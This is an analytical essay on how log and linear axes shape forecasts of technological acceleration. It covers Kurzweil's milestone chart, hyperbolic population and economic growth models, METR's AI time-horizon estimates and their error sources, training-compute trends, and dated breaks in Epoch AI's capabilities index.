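Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. The gap was bound to be short, because the event after a month-old invention can't have come more than a month later.

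Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a log-log plot. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast should use a linear time axis. He was right that an axis of years before the present has no room for the future, but Drum had extended the chart only into the three past decades it left out. The problem comes from measuring time backwards from the present, not from log-log plots in general, which AI developers extend to larger amounts of compute with some success. Measuring time this way also weakens the chart as evidence of past acceleration.

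The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, claiming that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity "now". This claim is too strong. If all 128 events in the example go on the chart, every gap is 100 years, so the line is flat and doesn't point to any date.

But for a list like Modis's, Kelly, who imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800, is nearly right. If we remove the later milestones and measure ages from 1800, agriculture is 10,800 years old, and the gap to the next milestone is 56% of that age. The Renaissance is 339 years old, and the gap to the next milestone is 93% of that age. The points again lie just below the diagonal, and the line now leads to 1800.

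A real hyperbola would point to about the same date whenever the calculation was made. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an ancient Egyptian and a Roman with modern methods would both have predicted infinite growth around the early 21st century. Deciding between the two accounts requires calculations made in different periods, not a modern list with the end cut off. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another, in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981, and in about 2003 Alexander Panov got 2004. Three of the four dates are within 20 years of when they were calculated, which suits Kelly's account better, though four dates are too few to be conclusive.

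Linear axes can mislead in a similar way, because any exponential plotted on them seems to take off at the end. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) shows that stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent "knee" of a single exponential from time 70 to time 7. An exponential curve has no special point, although Kurzweil had written that several technologies were approaching such a knee.

### Modis's criticism and Korotayev's defence

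The data in Kurzweil's chart came from two articles by Modis, who was also one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. The articles drew on 14 sets of milestones. Modis explained that one set consisted of personal guesses and that another had arrived without dates, so Modis added them. Kurzweil counted an average of 13 of these sets as a fifteenth independent source. Modis also objected to Kurzweil's use of R-squared as a mark of quality, and argued that exponential growth eventually turns into an S-curve, so milestones would soon become less frequent.

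That forecast also rests on weak evidence. In an earlier version of the analysis, Modis predicted the next milestone for around 2033. Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The calculation assumes that all the main milestones are equally important, and six recent ones largely determine the fitted curve. Adding or removing one of those six could change the predicted date considerably.

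Korotayev defends the accelerating pattern, though not Kurzweil's interpretation of it. Dividing 1 by each gap gives a rate of milestones per year. Korotayev found that the rates in Modis's list closely follow

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is hyperbolic growth, whereas Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. Panov had compiled another list from entirely different sources, and it gave almost the same equation, with an end date of 2027. R-squared was 0.999 for both. Korotayev had been sceptical of the lists until they agreed so closely.

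The agreement is less impressive than it looks because, although Panov and Modis used different books, both looked back from about the year 2000 and spread their milestones over the orders of magnitude. That alone gives a hyperbola that ends near the present. The constant 2.054 only means that a typical gap is about 49% of the time remaining until that end point. R-squared also adds little, since it would still be about 0.997 over this range if each gap were a random share of its event's age, anywhere from 30% to 90%.

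Korotayev takes the 2029 end date as a sign that acceleration is about to give way to a slowdown rather than an explosion, because world population once followed the same kind of curve and then stopped following it.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Population is better evidence than a list of milestones, because nobody has to judge which people are important enough to count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it became infinite on that date. Korotayev gives a simplified version, with population in billions:

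N = 215/(2027 − t)

| Year | Curve (billions) | Approximate population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1850 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 31 | 7.8 |

A hyperbolic curve fits world population from 1000 to 1970 with an R-squared of 0.996. The data began to drop below the curve in the early 1970s, as birth rates fell. By 2000 the curve was 30% too high, but that gap would take up only 6% of the height of a logarithmic axis from 100 million to 10 billion. By 2020 the curve was at four times the actual population. Its equation implies a growth rate of 1/(2027 − t) in year t, or 14% in 2020, when the actual rate was about 1%.

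The chosen end date also affects how straight the line looks, because a hyperbola is straight on log-log axes only when plotted against the years remaining until its true end date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster and colleagues chose the date somewhat informally before fitting the line.

Suppose that population follows the curve above exactly, but someone plots it against the years until 2100. The line steepens from a slope of −1.07 in the year 1000 to −1.95 in 1950, as if growth had sped up beyond the old rule. If they use the years until 2000 instead, the line flattens from −0.97 to −0.65, as if growth had slowed. Both bends come from the choice of date, just as a wrong floor bends a loss curve. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the one with the straightest line has fitted the axis to the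 data, so the straightness is weaker evidence than if the date had been fixed in advance.

Roodman's own chart plots world output against the years until 2050, with both axes logarithmic. Roodman notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" on it. Much of this effect comes from the time axis, which compresses the millennia that early doublings took and stretches recent decades, so the acceleration largely disappears. World output doubled from 2000 to 2019, and those 19 years take up more than five times the width of the thousand years after 10,000 BCE.

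### One curve or several regimes?

Those who see a single process behind this history usually write the growth rate as

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is population or output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as y increases, and y becomes infinite at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason for this in 1993. A larger population has more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Better technology then supports a larger population. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population up to 1960, just before the growth rate began its long decline.

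Roodman estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The model also includes random shocks that carry over into later growth, as when an epidemic delays an invention. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data gave median dates from 2041 to 2060.

In the model, output starting from its 2019 level has about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching infinity. That figure assumes the model is correct, and Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. Recent growth is already too slow to fit the curve. With B at 0.55 and an end date of 2047, the equation without shocks gives a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, in 2019, whereas output that doubles in 19 years grows by about 3.7% a year. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman treats the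 forecast as a reason to take very large changes seriously, including a collapse, rather than as a date to plan for.

Nielsen (2015) takes the strongest version of this view in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*. Nielsen fitted hyperbolas to world and regional output and found no take-off from stagnation to growth. On a linear chart, a hyperbola seems to stagnate for centuries and then take off, even though the same equation describes it throughout, so the appearance of a take-off on such a chart is not enough to show that one happened.

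*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history with three exponential regimes: hunting, farming and industry. The sum of exponentials can accelerate for a long time. Suppose farming output starts at 100 and doubles every 1,000 years, while industrial output starts at 1 and doubles every 20 years. Total output at first grows by 0.1% a year. After 136 years the two sectors are equal and the total grows by 1.8% a year. After 272 years the growth rate is 3.4%, and it then levels off just below 3.5%. Someone with data from only the first 136 years could easily mistake the curve for a hyperbola.

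The two views lead to very different forecasts for the next few decades. A single hyperbola implies that the growth rate should already be rising fast, whereas exponential regimes allow it to stay constant until a new regime begins. The views differ less on whether growth could ever speed up again. Roodman reports that Hanson extended the pattern of past regimes and got a next regime in which output doubles in days or weeks.

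Plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy avoids choosing an end date. On log-log axes, hyperbolic growth appears as a sloping straight line, and a series of exponential regimes appears as flat steps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots doubling time against output in a similar chart, and reports that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. But distinguishing a slope from a few steps requires reliable growth rates from long before 1800.

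### How much do the early data show?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The growth rate clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off change of regime fits the data at least as well.

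An error in one population estimate can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Kremer and Roodman both use estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, the average doubling time falls from about 1,850 years before 1 CE to 1,130 years after it, so growth appears to speed up. If the population in 1 CE was actually 255 million, or 50% more, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 to 2,030 years, and growth slows down. One database that Roodman cites gives an uncertainty of 75% for the 1 CE figure.

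World output is even harder to estimate. For years before 1500 with no direct estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person rose with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Hanson's series has problems too. One prehistoric estimate Hanson preferred was half a million people, but Roodman found that multiplying its stated area by its population density gives 9.65 million.

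In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration, but still preferred a continuous curve. Three exponentials have more adjustable values than a hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit poorly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising for much of that period.

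Roodman's reply to the post pointed out that rejecting B = 1, a growth rate exactly proportional to output, would not reject accelerating growth, since any positive B leads to infinity. Roodman also fitted the model to output up to 1700 and tested it against the level that output had reached by 1820, which gave a p-value of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that growth came in bursts, as Hanson's view implies. Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are in the past.

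Garfinkel's objection seems to me the strongest in this dispute, because better statistics can't make up for population figures that may be guesses. But it rules out neither theory. The safest conclusion from the data is that growth was much faster after 1800 than before, and a single curve and a change of regime explain this about equally well.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Even good evidence of rising growth rates would not imply an infinite end point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies this for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to go from A₀ to infinity is

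∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If f(A) = A log A, the integral grows without limit as A increases, so capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", found this second kind of growth more plausible.

The table compares three curves that start at 1. In each, the growth rate is 10% a year at the start and 20% after ten years.

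| Year | Hyperbolic | Growth rate doubles every ten years | Growth rate rises by one point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 19 | 400 | 52 | 41 |
| 20 | Infinite | 76 | 55 |

All three curves bend upwards on a semi-log plot. After ten years they differ by only 12%, which is too small a difference to detect in noisy data. After 20 years, one is infinite and the other two are below 100.

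Ord argues that the key question is how long each round of improvement takes. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however large the gains. Even if the rounds keep getting shorter, infinitely many may not fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an unlimited total, while rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Likewise, ever shorter gaps between historical milestones need not converge on a date.

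Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need time to make new chips, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on, their speed doubles every three months for as long as the gains last. On a semi-log plot, the line bends upwards for almost four years and then runs straight. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to the bend would have forecast infinite speed after four years.

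## What the log axis of the METR time-horizon chart assumes

METR estimates an AI system's time horizon by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures, and that curve also has a logarithmic axis. The straight line on METR's chart therefore depends on two uses of the logarithm, first in estimating each point and again in drawing the trend.

### From task results to a time horizon

The suite that METR used until autumn 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR hired skilled professionals to do timed attempts at most of them and took the geometric mean of each task's successful times. A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR had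 no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates.

Each AI system attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

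odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants that METR estimates separately for each AI system. Taking logarithms gives

log(odds) = β (log h − log t)

This is a straight line if log odds are plotted against the logarithm of human time, and the chance of success follows a logistic curve. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

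Suppose an AI system passes 8 of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks and 2 of 10 attempts at four-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 for the short tasks and 1/4 for the long ones, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between 15 minutes and four hours on a logarithmic axis. That is one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. The odds fall 16-fold as human time rises 16-fold, so β is 1. If the analyst used human time itself instead of its logarithm, the halfway point would be just over two hours, so the same results would give about double the time horizon.

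The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

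### What equal steps on the chart mean

METR uses a logarithm twice. It first assumes that an AI system's odds of success fall by the same factor each time the time a human needs for a task doubles, whether from one minute to two or from 8 hours to 16. It then plots the resulting time horizons on a logarithmic axis against release dates.

If β is the same for every AI system, exponential growth in the time horizon h is equivalent to steady growth in the log odds of success on each task. Doubling h multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^β. If β is 1 and h doubles every seven months, those odds also double every seven months. The chance of completing a four-hour task would then rise from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% over 28 months.

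METR estimates a separate β for each system, but it found that a single shared value better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The correspondence is therefore a reasonable approximation, provided that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

### A flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that condition using METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and used the same spline for every AI system. Its steepness could vary, but it could not fall. The fitted spline therefore estimates how human time converts into difficulty for AI.

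Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's chart. An AI system with a 15-minute horizon did only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

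Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families left out of the fit. The new models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincided, so the flat region matters more for the middle of the chart than for its latest points.

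The line on the chart can bend even when ability improves steadily, if difficulty rises more slowly with human time over some range of tasks. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in human time, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2 units. If an AI developer's systems gain one unit of ability a year, their time horizon would take a year to go from 18 seconds to 3 minutes, about ten weeks to reach 30 minutes, and another year to reach five hours. The line would steepen for those ten weeks and then return to its earlier slope.

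METR's method largely smooths out this leap, because it fits a straight line through the flat region and uses an AI system's results on all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons with an R-squared of 0.996. A value that high is easy to get when the data span several orders of magnitude, but the match was also visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the spline's. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the hours on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian think people should stop calling this quantity a time horizon if difficulty isn't linear in log time.

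These assumptions do not cast doubt on the exponential growth itself. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not force the points onto a straight line when they are plotted against time.

It is also unknown how much difficulty increases with length for tasks longer than those in the suite. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, steady gains in ability will make the time horizon rise sharply. METR sees a good argument that this must happen eventually, because an AI system able to do everything people can do would have no finite time horizon. If long tasks are instead unusually hard for AI, the line on the chart will flatten.

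### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

To locate the 50% crossing, METR needs tasks that an AI system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The 228-task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. When METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks.

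The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extrapolating the logistic curve. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or just over two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

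With so few long tasks, results on very short ones can move the estimate. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

This follows from the formula, under which an AI system with a 12-hour horizon and β equal to 1 should fail a one-minute task only once in 721 attempts. If careless mistakes make it fail once in 50, a curve with the same horizon can match that rate only if β falls to about 0.6. If the system also completes 70% of four-hour tasks, a shallower curve through that point reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is 9.3 hours with β at 1 and 16.4 hours with β at 0.6. More tasks of 10 to 50 hours would help locate the 50% crossing directly and reduce this effect.

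METR also tried about ten other curves and methods, and the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions lowered the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks where Opus 4.6 did especially well. Other systems' horizons usually changed by only 5% to 10%, so the newest point on the chart was also the most sensitive to these choices.

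### Errors in the human times

If METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor c, every time horizon is wrong by that factor. On a log axis, this moves the whole line up or down by log c without changing its slope. An error factor that grows with task length does change the slope. The table shows what the true doubling time would be under three possible errors if METR measured a steady doubling time of seven months as horizons grew from one minute to 16 hours.

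| Error in METR's human times | True doubling time, horizons under 1 hour | True doubling time, horizons of 1 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All twice too long | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Correct at 1 minute, rising evenly on the log axis to twice too long at 16 hours | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Correct up to 1 hour, then rising to twice too long at 16 hours | 7.0 months | 9.3 months |

In the last case, the chart would show a straight line even though progress had slowed. The measured time horizon would double four times, from 1 hour to 16, when the true horizon had doubled only three times, from 1 hour to 8.

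*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the online writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyses these errors. METR's method treats the average of the successful human times as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in that average, for failed attempts and for tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of seven months, that would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about eight months.

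Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, but METR's alternative curves mostly raised those horizons. Moss's correction would mainly shift the level of the horizons, and Moss estimates that this would change forecast dates by no more than about a year.

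METR argues that errors related to task length should barely affect the long-run doubling time either, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000. The second row of the table supports this, since a twofold error spread over almost ten doublings changes the doubling time by only 11%. But METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so systematic errors in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In METR's 228-task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. This distortion would matter more to forecasters than an error in the long-run doubling time, because their extrapolations depend most on recent growth.

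The likely errors in long tasks also point in opposite directions. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR mostly cut off human attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successes. If half of the people need 4 hours for a task and the rest need 12, the recorded time is 4 hours, although the geometric mean for everyone is 6.9 hours. The cutoff doesn't affect ten-minute tasks, so this error grows with task length and makes AI progress look slower than it is.

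Random errors have the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true value, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have times that are too high. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but made little difference to systems before Opus 4.5, so it would reduce growth at the very end of the chart. METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

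The doubling time might also be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. Their times would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the chart would again understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on individual participants, and has asked METR to provide it.

### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

Gregory Lewis objects that AI capability has no natural scale. His objection would remain even if we knew exactly how long each task takes humans, because doubling the hours need not double the capability.

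Lewis illustrates this with Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon in hours, this upgrade would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis it is 1.3 doublings, which seems much more sensible. But if the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of capability, a straight line on METR's chart shows steady rather than exponential improvement.

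Lewis also found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that an AI system completes. The horizon doubles with roughly every six additional percentage points. Lewis suspects that this exponential growth comes from how people work, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. METR's staff were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, but few people would conclude that the staff were ten times as capable.

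In an online discussion of a similar argument, a METR researcher replied that the method doesn't automatically produce exponential growth. Many other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of human times to show such growth, and on some, human time predicts AI success poorly. The researcher agreed that human time probably grows exponentially with a task's complexity, since a complex task consists of several simpler ones. The researcher also guessed that, on tasks much longer than the horizon, doubling the horizon might speed up a user's work by a factor of only about 1.2. The user would step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to fix.

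METR lists as a limitation that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If the doubling time is seven months in both domains, that gap equals three to four years of progress. METR maintains that its most important result is the slope of the long-run trend, not the horizon of any particular model.

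Lewis's argument is strong against the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, but weaker against a forecast of the horizon itself. A prediction that AI will complete half of a defined set of week-long software tasks by 2028 can be right or wrong whatever the natural scale of capability is. The argument applies again if the forecaster then infers how much more useful or dangerous AI will be, or treats a bend in the chart as proof that capability sped up.

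Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be one such bend. About the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions, while most of the others take many steps. As with the ten-token answers discussed earlier, scores on multi-step tasks should rise faster than scores on single actions, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Lewis found that progress sped up at about the point where AI systems moved from single actions to multi-step tasks. But the first reasoning models also appeared in 2024, and Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive.

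## Dated breaks in training compute and benchmark scores

Several analyses have dated a speed-up in AI progress to 2024. Lewis suspects that the bend in METR's chart that year is due to measurement. Researchers had earlier dated breaks in the growth of training compute, and later revised both the dates and the growth rates.

### Eras of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted the compute of the largest training runs on a semi-log chart and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum described the years before 2012 as a separate era, in which compute doubled about every two years. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and put the first break around 2010 rather than 2012. They added another in late 2015, when companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest.

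| Analysis | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 2012 | 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI | From 2012 | 3.4 months | 12-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | From 2010 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models from late 2015 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |

The acceleration around 2010 is too large to be an artefact. Ten years of growth multiplies compute by 64 at the older rate and by a million at the newer one.

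The rate after the break is less certain. OpenAI's estimate depended heavily on its endpoints, the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute grew about 300,000-fold between them, which is 18 doublings in 61 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the doubling time would have been 4.1 months instead of 3.4.

The 2015 break depends on how the analyst groups the systems. The large-scale models started far above the older trend and then grew more slowly, so the same points can look like a jump followed by a slowdown, or like steady growth with a few outliers. Sevilla and several co-authors later founded Epoch AI, which refitted the trend to a larger database in 2024 and reported a single rate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its more recent figure for leading language models is about fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling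 time of just over five months.

### When compute estimates are too high

Companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. He added that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

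Even a large error is hard to see on a long-run chart. A chart of training compute since the 1950s covers about 25 orders of magnitude. If its axis is 16 cm tall, an estimate that is three times too high appears only 3 mm above its correct position.

As with METR's human times, errors in compute estimates distort the growth rate only if the factor by which they are off changes over time. Suppose that a chart shows steady fivefold annual growth, but its estimates were right up to 2024 and three times too high by 2026. Compute would appear to have risen 25-fold over those two years, but it would really have risen 8.3-fold, or 2.9-fold a year. The true doubling time would have lengthened from 5.2 to 7.8 months while the line on the chart stayed straight.

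Epoch AI's notes on individual models suggest how such errors arise. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch started from a public remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and assumed a price for computing. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, it worked backwards from benchmark scores. This last method overestimates compute if a model scored well because of better algorithms, and Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Estimates made this way also can't show whether the relation between compute and scores has changed, because they depend on that relation staying the same.

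Whether training compute growth has slowed since GPT-4 depends on which models the chart connects. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023, but only 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 estimate could be too low by a factor of three, which would raise the later rate to about 2.6-fold. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. A line from GPT-4 to Grok 4 rises 3.9-fold a year, only slightly below the rate before GPT-4.

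The 2026 Claude models are much further below the old trend. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached 2.6 × 10^27 operations by March 2026, at least 26 times what Anthropic used for most of that year's models. Other developers may have trained larger models. But even if the largest training runs stay on the old trend, a chart of the compute used to train the most capable models could now bend clearly downward, so a forecaster can't infer progress in capability from the compute trend alone.

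### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many of them, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If θ is a model's capability and b is a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with capability equal to the difficulty scores 50%. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are, so a model from 2022 and one from 2025 can get places on one scale without having taken any of the same tests.

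The formula is equivalent to log(odds) = a(θ − b), with natural logarithms, so each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A straight line on the index means exponential growth in those odds, even though the axis is linear. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those anchors are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the anchors, though Lewis's objection about the spacing of points still applies.

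### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record when they came out, tried 5,000 possible dates for the join, and got the best fit with April 8, 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 85% faster.

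| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The broken line had a lower BIC than a single line, 47.0 against 50.4, and also had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. The published figures imply that the break removed 42% of the squared error left by a single line, and that the slope changed by about 3.2 standard errors, above the threshold of roughly 2.5 that applies when the break date is found by searching the data. The proper threshold is probably somewhat higher because there are only 17 points, all of them records, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence of a bend.

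Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, three weeks after the end of the 90% interval for the date of the break.

One explanation is that the two lines have to meet. If the record jumped by 3 points when o1-preview came out and rose faster from then on, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one about five months before the jump, in April. The scores are at least consistent with this. The record rose by 10 points in the seven months from Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to the full o1 in December. It then rose by about 12 points in the next eleven months, so the pace after the jump was closer to 13 points a year than to 15.5.

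The slow pace before the break also depends on a few uncertain scores. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record was only 126.6 almost a year later. But GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, so the apparent pause in 2023 may exist only because its estimate is a few points too high.

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. October fits the arrival of reasoning models better than April does.

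### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves to allow for smoother accelerations as well as a single break. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is time in years.

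| Curve | Formula | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope |
| Broken line | A line with at most one break | Changes once, if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
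| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
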